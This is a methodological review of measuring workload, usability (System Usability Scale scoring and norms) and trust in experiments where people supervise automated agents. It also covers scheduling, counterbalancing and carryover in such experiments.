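Trying harder can raise both performance and reported workload, as it did in the 1984 experiments. Operators can also put in more effort to hold performance steady when a task gets harder. Hancock and Matthews (2019), cited by Babaei and colleagues, describe how people monitor the demands on them and change their strategy to keep performance where they want it. Suppose operators choose the right vehicle on 82% of missions with either of two displays, but their workload score is 45 with the first and 60 with the second. Accuracy is equal in this session, but operators using the second display may not be able to keep up the extra effort through a long shift.

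A better aid can also improve performance without making the work feel easier. If a graph saves operators ten seconds of calculation, they may spend that time checking the fuel numbers they used to skip. Accuracy then rises while workload stays the same. An experimenter who predicted lower workload might count this as a failure, although operators are getting more done for the same effort.

Extra information can add work even when it helps. In one of the earlier tracking experiments, a display that predicted the cursor's movement improved control, but people rated the workload higher than their performance would suggest. They had to watch the prediction as well as the cursor.

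Performance can also influence the ratings. Operators who see that they are doing badly may report more workload, and they rate their own performance in one of the six items in the index. When operators get feedback after every mission, as in the vehicle task, knowing their results therefore produces some correlation between accuracy and the index. Experimenters who want to know whether workload predicts accuracy should repeat the analysis without the performance item.

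Hart notes that watching for rare events can produce very high workload ratings even though the operator has little to do, partly because it is boring. An agent that leaves the operator nothing to do but wait for its mistakes may therefore reduce workload less than its designers expect.

### Supervising one or two agents at a time

*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how workload changes when operators supervise more agents at once. One agent recommended uncrewed vehicles, much like the Recommender. The other kept a ship on a set path, and the operator judged from four readings whether to leave it alone, watch it more closely or take over.

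Twelve students worked under four conditions. They handled agents either one at a time or two at once, and the simultaneous or consecutive agents were either the same type or different types. Every condition had eight vehicle tasks and eight ship tasks, so the total work was the same.

The average score on the Task Load Index was 39.79 with one agent at a time and 48.33 with two (p < .001). Mixing agent types raised the score less, from 42.71 to 45.42 (p = .03). Self-rated situation awareness on the SART questionnaire fell from 24.96 to 16.63 when students handled two agents at once (p = .001), but part of that fall may come from SART also measuring the rise in workload.

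The experiment is good evidence that dividing attention between two agents feels harder than alternating between them. Xu and colleagues report no performance scores for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the students also made more mistakes. They also do not report how long each condition lasted. If students finished the paired tasks in less time, the faster pace could explain some of the extra workload. The temporal demand ratings might have helped settle this, but the paper gives only total scores.

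Xu and colleagues also do not say how they calculated those totals. Every average they report is consistent with whole-number scores, which they would get by adding six ratings instead of averaging them. The scale may therefore not run from 0 to 100, so a rise of 8.5 points may be larger or smaller than it looks.

Their second experiment, with 22 new students, did measure performance. When the agents showed their reasoning as well as their conclusions, workload fell from about 42 to 36 (p < .001) and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82% (p = .001). The fuller displays did some of the calculation and diagnosis for the students, which probably explains why both improved. Vogl and colleagues concluded the opposite about transparent displays and aviators' workload, but their averages did not support that.

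### Four levels of autonomy

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) kept the number of agents at four and varied how much the agents did. Each agent was a simulated drone that searched a desert route and photographed possible targets. The operator had to make sure the team correctly labelled every target as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route without enemies for a convoy.

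The 41 participants flew a five-minute mission at each level of autonomy, in varying orders:

- Manual: the agent photographed a target and the operator labelled it.
- Advice: the agent also suggested a label, but the operator had to enter one.
- Consent: the agent selected a label, which the operator confirmed or changed.
- Veto: the agent labelled the target and filed it as solved. The operator could review the label and change it.

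The agents missed two targets on each mission. They also mislabelled two of those they found, except under manual control, where they did no labelling.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (Task Load Index) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

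Consent and veto produced significantly better identification, lower workload and less distress than manual control and advice. Advice barely helped, even though the agent suggested every label. Participants commented that they still had to check each picture and enter the label themselves, which may explain why.

Much of the gain with consent and veto came from the agents. They found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 of them correctly, so an operator who accepted every label and did nothing else would have scored about 85%. With veto, people raised that score by less than four percentage points.

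People also left more wrong labels uncorrected as the agents gained autonomy, and they left the most under veto. People with veto also found the fewest of the targets that the agents had missed. Total accuracy stayed high because the agents made few mistakes, but accuracy under veto could have been much lower with less reliable agents.

Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent and say that it gave the best results on all their performance measures. Their data do not quite support that claim, since people corrected more wrong labels with advice than with consent, and nobody with advice chose a wrong route. The route choices are weak evidence, because even the largest difference, four errors with manual control and none with advice, could be chance (p = .125 on an exact test). Consent still looks like the best compromise, because it matched veto on accuracy and people caught more of the agents'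 mistakes with it.

Workload ratings alone would not have revealed the problem with veto. The workload score was 1.5 points lower for veto than for consent. This difference was not significant, but that does not prove the two were equally demanding. The lower score could mean that veto made supervision easier, or that operators did less of it. The simulation marked each target that an operator had opened for review, so counting those marks would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but Rebensky and colleagues do not report the counts.

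## Measuring usability

Operators may find the vehicle task demanding because the decisions are hard or because the display is awkward. Experimenters usually measure perceived usability with the System Usability Scale (SUS), which has ten statements that operators rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) after using the system.

John Brooke developed the System Usability Scale (SUS) in the mid-1980s at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker that wanted a quick way to compare versions of its office software. According to Brooke's *SUS: A Retrospective*, 20 colleagues rated two programs on 50 candidate statements. People generally found one program easy, while even skilled users found the other almost impossible. Brooke's group kept ten statements, five positive and five negative, whose ratings correlated strongly with each other.

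Statements chosen this way should be good at separating excellent software from terrible software, but most experiments on agents compare two versions of one display, which requires a much finer distinction. The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) also notes that Brooke's 1996 chapter on the scale reported no test of reliability or validity. Bangor, Kortum and Miller later analyzed 2,324 completed questionnaires and found that people's ten answers were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha = .91, where 1 is perfect), a result they cite in *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean* (2009). This consistency doesn't show that the scale measures usability, because answers could be just as consistent if all ten statements measured how much people liked the product.

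### Scoring the answers

The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones are negative. The experimenter subtracts 1 from the answer to each odd-numbered statement and subtracts the answer to each even-numbered statement from 5, so each statement is worth 0 to 4 points. The experimenter then adds up the points and multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100.

| Statement, in short | Answer | Points |
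|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
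| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

This operator gets 13 points from the odd statements and 15 from the even ones, so the score is 28 × 2.5 = 70.

A common mistake is to reverse the even answers without converting any answers to the 0–4 range. The even answers then become 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3, the total is 38, and the score is 95. This mistake always adds 25 points, so a poor system that should score 45 would get a respectable 70.

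Gegoff and colleagues (2025) describe scoring the System Usability Scale by reversing the even items, adding up all the items and multiplying by 2.5. They don't mention converting the responses from a 1–5 scale to 0–4. They probably just left this step out of the description, because they give the range as 0 to 100, which is correct only with the conversion. If they left it out of the calculation too, their averages of about 57 and 63 should be about 32 and 38.

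The answers in the table are a poor test of scoring software because their raw values also add up to 28, so software that reverses nothing would still produce 70. A better test is the most favourable set of answers, with 5 for every odd statement and 1 for every even one. Correct scoring gives 100, reversing the even answers without converting to the 0–4 scale gives 125, and multiplying the raw total by 2.5 gives 75.

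Brooke alternated positive and negative statements so that people would stop and think about each one. An operator who gives every statement the same rating scores 50, whatever the rating. Experimenters therefore need to look at the individual answers to tell a careless operator from one with a middling opinion. The alternation also causes mistakes, because some people overlook that a statement is negative. Brooke mentions a later version with only positive statements and admits that the original might have looked different if he were starting again.

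### What a score of 70 means

An average score of 70 is very slightly below the middle of the 273 studies that Bangor and colleagues collected, mostly of websites, mobile phones and automated telephone menus. Half of the study averages were below 70.5, a quarter were below 62.6 and a quarter were above 77.8. Scores are not percentages, so a score of 70 does not mean that the operator completed 70% of the missions or that the display is better than 70% of other systems.

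These norms apply to study averages. Individual scores vary more. While 18% of people gave a score below 50, fewer than 5% of studies had an average that low.

Bangor and colleagues also asked 964 people to describe the product's user-friendliness with one of seven labels.

| Label chosen | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best imaginable | 90.9 | 13.4 | 16 |
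| Excellent | 85.5 | 10.4 | 289 |
| Good | 71.4 | 11.6 | 345 |
| OK | 50.9 | 13.8 | 211 |
| Poor | 35.7 | 12.6 | 72 |
| Awful | 20.3 | 11.3 | 22 |
| Worst imaginable | 12.5 | 13.1 | 4 |

A score of 70 is closest to "good", but the labels overlap a lot, and someone who scores a product at 61 could easily call it "OK" or "good". Bangor and colleagues regret using "OK" because some product teams took it to mean that nothing needed fixing, although a product averaging 51 would be near the bottom of the collection.

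The meaning of a score also depends on which products experimenters compare it with. Phones averaged 65.9 and graphical computer interfaces 76.2, so a score of 70 is above average for a phone but below average for a graphical computer interface. The vehicle display is more like a graphical computer interface than a phone.

With few operators, even a correctly scored average is imprecise. *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting of Small Sample System Usability Scale Scores* notes that the usual confidence intervals for small samples can extend past the ends of the scale or span several labels. If 12 operators average 70 with a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 80, which overlaps all four quartiles of Bangor's collection.

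### When the system is an agent

An agent gives advice that may be wrong, whereas an office program mostly does what its user asks. Operators who rate "the system" could therefore be judging the display, such as whether its bar graph is easy to read, how often the advice was right, or how easy it is to agree with the advice. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the recommended vehicle was larger than the alternative and had a yellow outline. An operator who clicked on it every time without reading anything could honestly report that the system was simple, quick to learn and not at all cumbersome.

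Better advice could therefore raise the score even if the display stays the same. If a more accurate agent raises operators' ratings of their confidence and their willingness to use the system often by one point each, the SUS score rises by 5, about as much as the difference between the two displays that Gegoff and colleagues compared. This is a realistic concern because operators in the vehicle experiments rated usability higher when the agent was more reliable, and also when it made recommendations instead of only displaying information.

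The ambiguity may also help explain why results conflict. Bhaskara describes one vehicle study in which usability ratings rose when the display included the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and another in which adding uncertainty lowered them. An operator who learns that the agent is uncertain might rate the display higher for showing this, or rate the advice lower because of it.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by telling operators exactly what "the system" includes. They can also keep the ten statements unchanged and add separate questions afterwards, such as how easy the information was to find, how useful the recommendations were, and how easy it was to disagree with them. To find out how much the advice affects the rating, they can test each display with both a more reliable agent and a less reliable one.

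Rewriting the statements themselves is riskier. In a 2007 comment on Meiert's *Revitalizing SUS, the System Usability Scale*, Brooke objected that attempts to make the scale more "relevant" effectively invalidate it. In a later retrospective, however, he accepted some changes. Researchers had found that "awkward" can replace "cumbersome", which confused some non-native speakers, and that "product", "application" or "website" can replace "system" without changing the results.

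These positions are compatible because the harmless wording changes all still refer to the same thing. "The Recommender" refers to the adviser instead, which may draw operators' attention away from the map, the weightings and the rest of the screen. Experimenters can still compare two displays fairly if operators rate both with the same wording, but they have no good reason to assume that a Recommender score of 70 would fall in the middle of the scores for a collection of websites and phones.

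Brooke's career gives a further reason for caution, because supervising an agent is usually closer to Brooke's earlier work than to the office software that came later. The earlier work was on displays for people diagnosing faults in industrial plants and on decision aids for doctors. Opinions about usability were not a major factor there, because safety depended on people reaching the right conclusion efficiently and with few mistakes. They became important with office software, where a reputation for being difficult could raise support costs and put off buyers.

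### Do people perform better with systems they rate highly?

ISO 9241-11, the international standard that Brooke helped to develop, divides usability into effectiveness (whether people achieve their goals), efficiency (how much time and effort they need) and satisfaction. The SUS questionnaire covers only satisfaction. Experimenters could use it in place of measuring effectiveness and efficiency only if satisfaction correlated closely with both.

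In 1994, Nielsen and Levy reviewed 57 studies and found that people preferred the design they performed better with in about three-quarters of cases. MeasuringU's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* gives the correlation between performance and preference in this line of research as .44. In 2000, however, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in their own experiment or in a selection of published papers, and they recommended measuring all three.

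Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, improved on both by working from raw data. They requested the data behind 386 papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies. Satisfaction had an average correlation of .16 with effectiveness and .20 with efficiency. Both were weak, although more than 80% of the studies found a positive correlation.

Two years later, Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, reported much stronger correlations from 90 usability tests, most of them run by companies on their own products. The table compares the two analyses on specific measures. A positive number means that more satisfied people also did better.

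| Satisfaction correlated with | Hornbæk and Law, mostly end-of-session ratings | Sauro and Lewis, ratings at the end | Sauro and Lewis, ratings after each task | Sauro and Lewis, ratings after each task, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | – | .24 | .42 | .51 |
| Working faster | .15 | .25 | .43 | .47 |
| Making fewer errors | .20 | .16 | .45 | .44 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in when people gave their ratings. The two analyses found similarly weak correlations with performance for ratings given at the end of a session, which is when experimenters use SUS. Ratings given straight after each task correlated more strongly with performance on that task. Sauro and Lewis suggest that end-of-session ratings also reflect earlier experience with the product and feelings about the brand, and may depend too much on the first or last task.

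If ratings and performance follow a normal distribution, someone who gives an above-average rating at the end has about a 58% chance of also being above average at completing tasks. With ratings after each task, the chance is about 64%. A single question after each task, such as "How easy was that mission?", is therefore a useful addition to SUS. In the vehicle task, operators should answer it before they find out whether they chose correctly, because otherwise they may rate the result instead.

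The correlation also depends on how it is calculated. The last column of the table averages seven methods, some of which compare people and some of which compare tasks. When Sauro and Lewis compared task averages, satisfaction and completion correlated at .68. If missions with three hazards are both harder and more annoying than missions with none, average satisfaction and performance will correlate strongly across missions, even when operators who like the display choose no better than those who dislike it.

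Nielsen and Levy compared designs, which is closer to what an experimenter with two displays wants to know. Averaging over a group partly cancels out differences between people, so the design people like more can usually be the one they perform better with, even if individual ratings predict little. Still, in about a quarter of cases, people preferred the design they did worse with. According to Research Collective's *performance vs preference*, the Nielsen Norman Group compared 298 designs in 2012 and again found a positive correlation with many exceptions.

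For anyone studying agents, the most important distinction may be between kinds of error. Hornbæk and Law separate errors made along the way, such as a wrong click, from errors in the finished result. The first kind correlated .44 with efficiency and the second only .16, partly because a wrong click takes time to correct. Sauro and Lewis add that people may not notice errors in the result, and unnoticed errors can hardly affect their ratings. Accepting wrong advice is an error of this second kind. Participants in the vehicle task find out a moment later, but an operator in the field might not find out for hours and could give the system an excellent rating in the meantime.

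People are not very good at judging their own results, either. In six of Hornbæk and Law's studies, the average correlation between participants' estimates of how well they had done and their actual effectiveness was .22, not significantly different from zero.

Sauro and Lewis think the correlations among task times, completion rates, errors and satisfaction justify combining them into one usability score. By their calculation, this score would keep about 54% of the variation in the separate measures. Hornbæk and Law argue that a single score loses too much information. Their objection is convincing for experiments with agents, because a display that makes it easier to agree with the agent could improve speed and satisfaction enough to raise the combined score, even if users accepted more of the agent's errors.

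*Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation*, a 2021 handbook chapter, still contrasted these two analyses, but neither closely matches human-agent teams. Hornbæk and Law left out driving and aviation, and many of their studies involved pointing at things or finding information. Typical tasks in Sauro and Lewis's data were filing an expense report and loading paper into a printer. With an agent, the correlation could even be negative. In the first convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, the group that made the best decisions gave the lowest usability ratings.

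### Observing usability directly

Brooke never expected SUS to show what was wrong with a program. The laboratory recorded its sessions on video, so the researchers could watch the tapes when a score was low. Experimenters today can also have the software record every click, which makes it much easier to count the places where operators get stuck.

One measure of usability is how many of the necessary steps operators complete. In a difficult vehicle mission, the operator should read the weightings, find the hazards on each route, and compare them with the agent's bar graph before choosing. If the bar graph is in a panel that operators have to open, the software can record how often they open it. These records are good evidence of when operators did not check the graph, but they do not prove that operators read it after opening the panel. Because the easier missions depend on a single capability,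 skipping a step is sometimes sensible, so experimenters should list the necessary steps for each mission in advance.

Interface errors are actions that the operator did not intend. An operator who decides on Plan B but clicks Plan A has made an interface error, whereas one who adds up the delays incorrectly and chooses the wrong vehicle has made an error of judgement. Both look the same in the accuracy score, and if Plan A was wrong, both count as misuse of the agent. Experimenters can identify some interface errors by giving operators two seconds to undo a choice and counting how often they do. People also undo choices because they change their minds, so it helps to ask briefly after each reversal whether the first choice was a slip.

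Requests for help are easy to count, but the number depends on the experimenter as well as the display. Operators ask more often when someone friendly is sitting beside them, and those who misunderstand the display without realising it will not ask at all. Experimenters should therefore answer from a fixed script and record what each question was about, because several questions about the same symbol are a clear sign that it needs changing.

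To measure time to learn, an experimenter has to define "learned". They might count the practice missions until an operator gets at least eight of the last ten right. If each mission is a choice between two vehicles, an operator who guesses has about a 5% chance of doing this in any given set of ten, and the overall chance grows with every extra mission. Requiring nine out of ten cuts the chance to about 1% per set. Some operators will never reach the target, and the experimenter should report how many, because leaving them out would make a confusing display look easy to learn.

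These measures are more useful than a questionnaire when the experimenter wants to know what to fix, or when operators have no other system to compare with. They are also better for judging whether a display will suit professionals. Brooke gives the example of the early Unix command line, whose two-letter commands baffle most people. It was highly usable for the computer scientists who built it, because they were used to symbols and worked on noisy terminals that printed ten characters a second. Similarly, students might give a dense display a low rating after two hours, while trained operators might work faster with it after a week. Hornbæk and Law report that *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures* (Kissel, 1995) found a weak link between ratings and performance that depended on computer experience, so a correlation measured in students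 may not hold for professionals.

A questionnaire is better for finding out whether people would want to use the system, which matters if they will be free to switch it off. It also allows rough comparisons between systems that do different jobs. Clicks and completed steps in the vehicle task have no equivalent in an air traffic control display, but operators can say whether they found either system cumbersome.

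## Scheduling the conditions and the questionnaires

Operators can rate only what they have just used, so an experiment's schedule limits which ratings it can collect. In a 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether operators use advice more accurately when they can choose between low and high transparency. They changed the schedule between the two experiments.

### Mixed missions and separate blocks

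In the first experiment, 73 operators completed 100 missions with low and high transparency in random order, and another 50 in which they chose the display. At the start of each mission, operators had six seconds to study the weightings and hazards before the advice appeared, and then rated how difficult the mission looked. They filled in the workload, trust and usability questionnaires once after each block, so a single set of ratings covered both low and high transparency. As a result, nobody can tell which display operators trusted more.

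In the second experiment, 88 new operators completed three blocks of 50 missions, one with low transparency, one with high transparency, and one in which they chose the level. The order of the blocks varied. Operators rated their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission, and rated trust and usability after every block.

| High compared with low transparency | Experiment 1 (mixed) | Experiment 2 (separate blocks) |
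|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher (92% and 88%) | Higher (d = .46) |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity (d′) | No significant difference | No significant difference overall (p = .07) |
| Response bias (c) | More agreement (−0.48 and −0.30) | No significant difference (p = .050) |
| Decision time | No significant difference | Faster (d = .27) |
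| Workload | No separate rating | No significant difference (p = .050) |
| Trust | No separate rating | Slightly higher, not significant (p = .051) |
| Usability | No separate rating | No significant difference |

Choosing the display did not clearly improve sensitivity in either experiment. Operators reported higher workload in the block with choices than in the mixed block (p = .02), and in the second experiment they trusted the agent more when they could choose the display than when transparency was low (p = .03).

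These results are weaker than those of the 2024 experiment, in which Tatasciore and colleagues found that high transparency improved hit rate, sensitivity, decision time and all three ratings. They suspect that mixing the displays contributed, because operators who keep switching between them may never learn to read the bar graph quickly. That is plausible, but the two experiments do not test it. The researchers also removed the six-second preview, the difficulty rating and a warning about high-risk missions, and any of these changes could explain why the second experiment came closer to the earlier results.

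Mixing trials of the two displays means that practice and tiredness affect both equally. Experimenters can still get separate ratings for each display by asking after every trial. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), people watched 27 videos of a self-driving car in random order and gave six ratings after each. Full questionnaires are too long to give after every trial, so experimenters who want them for each display need separate blocks.

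### What practice does to a comparison

When each display has its own block, experimenters usually have half the operators start with each display, which is called counterbalancing. Suppose high transparency adds 4 points to accuracy and practice in the first block adds another 4 to the second. If every operator used the high-transparency display second, its measured advantage would be 8 points instead of 4.

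| | First block | Second block | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency first | 78% | 86% | +8 |
| High transparency first | 82% | 82% | 0 |

The average difference of 4 points is correct. High transparency helps everyone equally in this example, but practice cancels the measured benefit in one group and doubles it in the other. Someone who looked at the two groups separately might therefore conclude that high transparency helps only people who have already practised with the low version.

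In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) asked 25 students, most with some military training, to command two simulated missions protecting a convoy. In one mission, a decision aid tracked where they looked and highlighted important changes they had missed. Students who did the unaided mission first performed much better with the aid (p < .001), while those who had the aid first did about equally well on both missions (p = .770). Jei and colleagues suggest that the aid may work best for people who already know the task.

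Practice alone could produce the same result. Comparing the two groups' averages over both missions can help separate the explanations. If the aid helped only after practice, the group that had it second should have the higher average. The averages did not differ significantly (p = .543), which slightly favours practice alone, although 25 people are too few to settle the question.

In the second vehicle experiment, high transparency had a significant benefit only after practice, so a single block would have missed it. Operators improved between the first block and the last whatever display they had. Among operators in their first block, high transparency made no significant difference to hit rate, sensitivity or decision time. Among those in their last block, it improved all three by 0.60 to 0.66 standard deviations.

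These comparisons are too small to establish whether operators need practice before transparency helps them, since each involves only about 29 people per display. With groups that small, the comparison in the first block had a little over a one in three chance of detecting the benefit of 0.43 standard deviations that the researchers expected. The sensitivity benefit was between −0.26 and 0.26 in the first block and 0.60 in the last, but the change is uncertain enough that chance could explain much of it.

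By the last block, operators had also used the other displays. Some of those who finished with low transparency had got used to the bar graph and then had to work without it, which could have lowered their scores and made high transparency look better.

In the first experiment, too, high transparency raised the hit rate only among operators who did the mixed block second. But each operator used both displays, and the reported degrees of freedom (72 and 70) fit a test that treats each person's two scores as coming from different people. Such a test usually detects fewer real differences than a paired one, so the lack of a significant effect among those who did the mixed block first is only weak evidence that transparency did not help them.

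Experimenters should decide in advance which stage of learning their claim is about. For a display that people will use every day, experimenters can train operators until scores level off and then start the comparison. For one that people will use rarely, such as an emergency display, the first block is the more realistic test.

### The same people or different people

Testing every operator with every display greatly reduces the number of operators needed. If r is the correlation between a person's scores with two displays, the number needed is roughly (1 − r)/2 times the total for separate groups. With r = .5, that is a quarter. The first vehicle experiment, which had 73 operators, would need about 280 if each of them used only one display.

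Separate groups are still necessary when what operators learn in one condition would affect their responses in the next. Someone who has spent an hour with an agent that is often wrong may stay suspicious of a better one. This is a good reason to use different operators for each combination of reliability and transparency, as Gegoff and colleagues did in 2023. With 193 people, they could detect a fairly small difference in workload, which was 53.0 with high transparency and 57.6 with medium (p = .03).

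Experimenters can also combine the two approaches. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, every operator used both levels of transparency, but only one group received feedback advising them to take more care. Once operators have received that advice, they can no longer be tested as if they hadn't.

Counterbalancing controls for practice that affects every condition equally, but it does not fully control for carryover, in which one condition changes how people respond to the next. Researchers often test for carryover and continue as planned if the result is not significant, but these tests have low statistical power. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people supervising several AI coding agents, 16 participants rated two sessions. None of the five ratings differed significantly between the first session and the second, but only a difference of more than half a standard deviation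 would have been significant. The paper acknowledges that learning and carryover remain possible.

A larger sample does not always make carryover detectable. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) reanalyzes existing experiments, including one on how party cues affect political opinions. In one comparison of 236 people, the estimated carryover (0.093) was larger than the effect (0.085) but still not statistically significant. Where carryover is likely, it is safer to recruit enough people to compare the conditions using the first blocks alone.

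Sometimes experimenters cannot vary the order of conditions. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) had all 40 drivers use an automated car in a low-risk simulation first and a high-risk one second. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7. They argue that trust normally rises with use, so the fixed order would have made the fall smaller. The argument is convincing for such a large fall, but it depends on knowing whether practice raises or lowers the ratings.

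### Training and the agent's first mistake

Operators in the 2025 vehicle experiments watched a 25-minute presentation, practised 20 missions unaided, and then watched a presentation about the agent before starting the scored missions. Tatasciore and colleagues describe no practice with the agent itself, so operators apparently learned to use the bar graph during the scored missions. The researchers acknowledge that operators' skill had not levelled off.

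Jei and colleagues trained students to a standard. The students answered questions about six screenshots, then repeated a practice mission until they had used the main controls and finished with at least a quarter of the convoy's health left. This took 45 to 60 minutes. Training to a standard prevents the slowest learners from starting the experiment confused, but it does not guarantee that everyone has stopped improving.

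Experimenters also need to schedule the agent's mistakes. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, asked 359 people to review boxes that an image classifier had supposedly drawn around blurred faces. Everyone saw 40 images, and the classifier was right on 60% of them, but some people saw most of the mistakes in the first half and others in the second. On difficult images where the classifier's box was wrong, people who saw the mistakes early agreed with it slightly less. Their final boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19% on average, compared with 24% for people who saw the mistakes late. Trust and perceived accuracy were almost identical on the questionnaire (3.06 and 3.13 out of 7), so the ratings alone would not have revealed this small difference in behaviour.

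In a second experiment with 354 people, Pesenti and colleagues varied the classifier's accuracy in the first of two sessions, then told everyone that the classifier had been updated. Earlier accuracy did not affect agreement in the second session. The announcement may have encouraged people to start afresh, but the experiment had no comparison group that didn't receive it. Ebinger and colleagues similarly told drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation. Experimenters can use this technique when a new block brings a new agent, but it would make little sense when only the display changes.

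The timing of a failure matters more when trust is rated only at the end. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies with apparently conflicting results. Late failures damaged trust more in the study that used a questionnaire after the task, while early failures damaged it more in the study that summed ratings taken during the task. The timing of the ratings could explain both results. A final questionnaire measures trust before it has recovered from a late failure, while a sum includes more of the recovery period after an early one.

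To avoid this, Ebinger and colleagues asked for a trust rating before and after each failure. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. In the vehicle task, experimenters can put the incorrect recommendations at the same positions in every block and keep them out of the last few missions before a questionnaire.

### Conditions that operators cannot rate

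An operator working unaided has no agent to trust, so experimenters should leave the trust score blank for that condition. Entering zero or the midpoint of the scale would record an opinion the operator never gave. Experimenters can still compare workload with and without the agent, and ask operators in the unaided condition how confident they are in their own decisions.

Experimenters can collect a trust rating before the operator first encounters the agent, but it measures expectations. It is useful as a baseline for later ratings and should not be used as the trust score for an unaided condition.

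The problem can also arise when operators control the display. In the second vehicle experiment, 21 of the 88 operators never chose high transparency and 12 chose it on every mission. More than a third of the ratings for "own choice" therefore came from people who stayed with one display. These ratings show what operators think of having the option, but they are weak evidence about the experience of switching. Experimenters can report the ratings separately for people who used both displays.

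### Asking during the task or afterwards

A rating given after a block covers perhaps 20 minutes of work. Psychologists have found that memories of unpleasant experiences depend heavily on the worst moment and the end, and very little on how long they lasted. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, tested this with 401 people who added numbers for several minutes. The participants rated their effort about once a minute, and then their total effort a few minutes after finishing.

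The later ratings correlated most strongly with the average rating during the task (.77), followed by the highest (.71) and the last (.66), and did not correlate with the length of the task (−.03). A rating after the block is a reasonable summary of how hard the work felt, though probably a little too high. People remembered an effort of 5.09 out of 7, while their ratings during the task had averaged 4.68. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (2026) reports a stronger link with the peak and the end than with the average, but people in that study reconstructed their page-by-page feelings afterwards, so memory could have influenced both sets of ratings.

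Ratings collected during the task can show when an opinion changed. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) points out that even regular surveys can miss the event that caused the change, and proposes letting people change their rating whenever they like. The drawback is that the absence of a new rating is ambiguous, since the operator may be content or just busy.

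In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had nineteen participants rate trust and workload every 7.5 minutes and fill in longer questionnaires after each session. The participants did the same four kinds of task as the Army aviators in earlier studies, with an agent that could take over one task at a time. Everyone spent one session of 52.5 minutes with an agent that followed fixed rules. In another session, some worked with an agent that had learned from recordings of earlier participants, and the rest worked with a version that kept learning during the session.

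| | Fixed rules | Learned beforehand | Kept learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the task (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| "I trust the AI", afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| "The AI works reliably", afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
| Workload during the task (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Workload afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

The three agents ranked the same on workload whether participants rated it during or after the task. For trust, Singh and colleagues report that the agent trained beforehand scored highest during the task and the agent that kept learning scored highest afterwards. Much of this reversal probably comes from differences between the questions. The three agents scored almost the same on "I trust the AI", the post-task statement closest to the one used during the task. The agent that kept learning scored higher than the others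 on statements about its reliability and competence.

Timing may still have contributed. Every session ended with a period of overload, when trust was low, and this could have strongly affected answers to the final questionnaire. The agent that kept learning may also have improved by the end. The final ratings would then reflect the finished agent, while the average during the task would include its early attempts. But only nine or ten people used each learning agent, so these differences could also be due to chance. An experimenter who wants to compare ratings from the two times should ask exactly the same question at both.

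Asking operators questions during a task can change what they do. In the first vehicle experiment, operators who could choose the display rated each mission's difficulty just before choosing. Their ratings averaged 5.54 out of 10 before choosing high transparency and 3.86 before choosing low. Some may have felt they ought to ask for more information after rating a mission as hard. However, the rating did not seem to make operators choose high transparency more often overall. They chose it on 39% of missions, compared with 43% in the second experiment, which had no difficulty rating.

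### Students, professionals and physical settings

Students are a reasonable choice for comparing two displays that would be new to anyone, but they are less suitable when the result depends on habits that take years to form, such as knowing which hazards are safe to ignore. The most suitable participants may be experts in the task who are new to the agent, because most professionals are in that position when a new system arrives. Ebinger and colleagues chose drivers on this basis. The drivers had held a licence for almost 14 years on average and had little or no experience of automated driving.

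Professionals are hard to recruit. With 24 of them using both displays, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than most of the transparency effects in the vehicle task. One solution is to work out the design with students and then test only the primary outcome with professionals.

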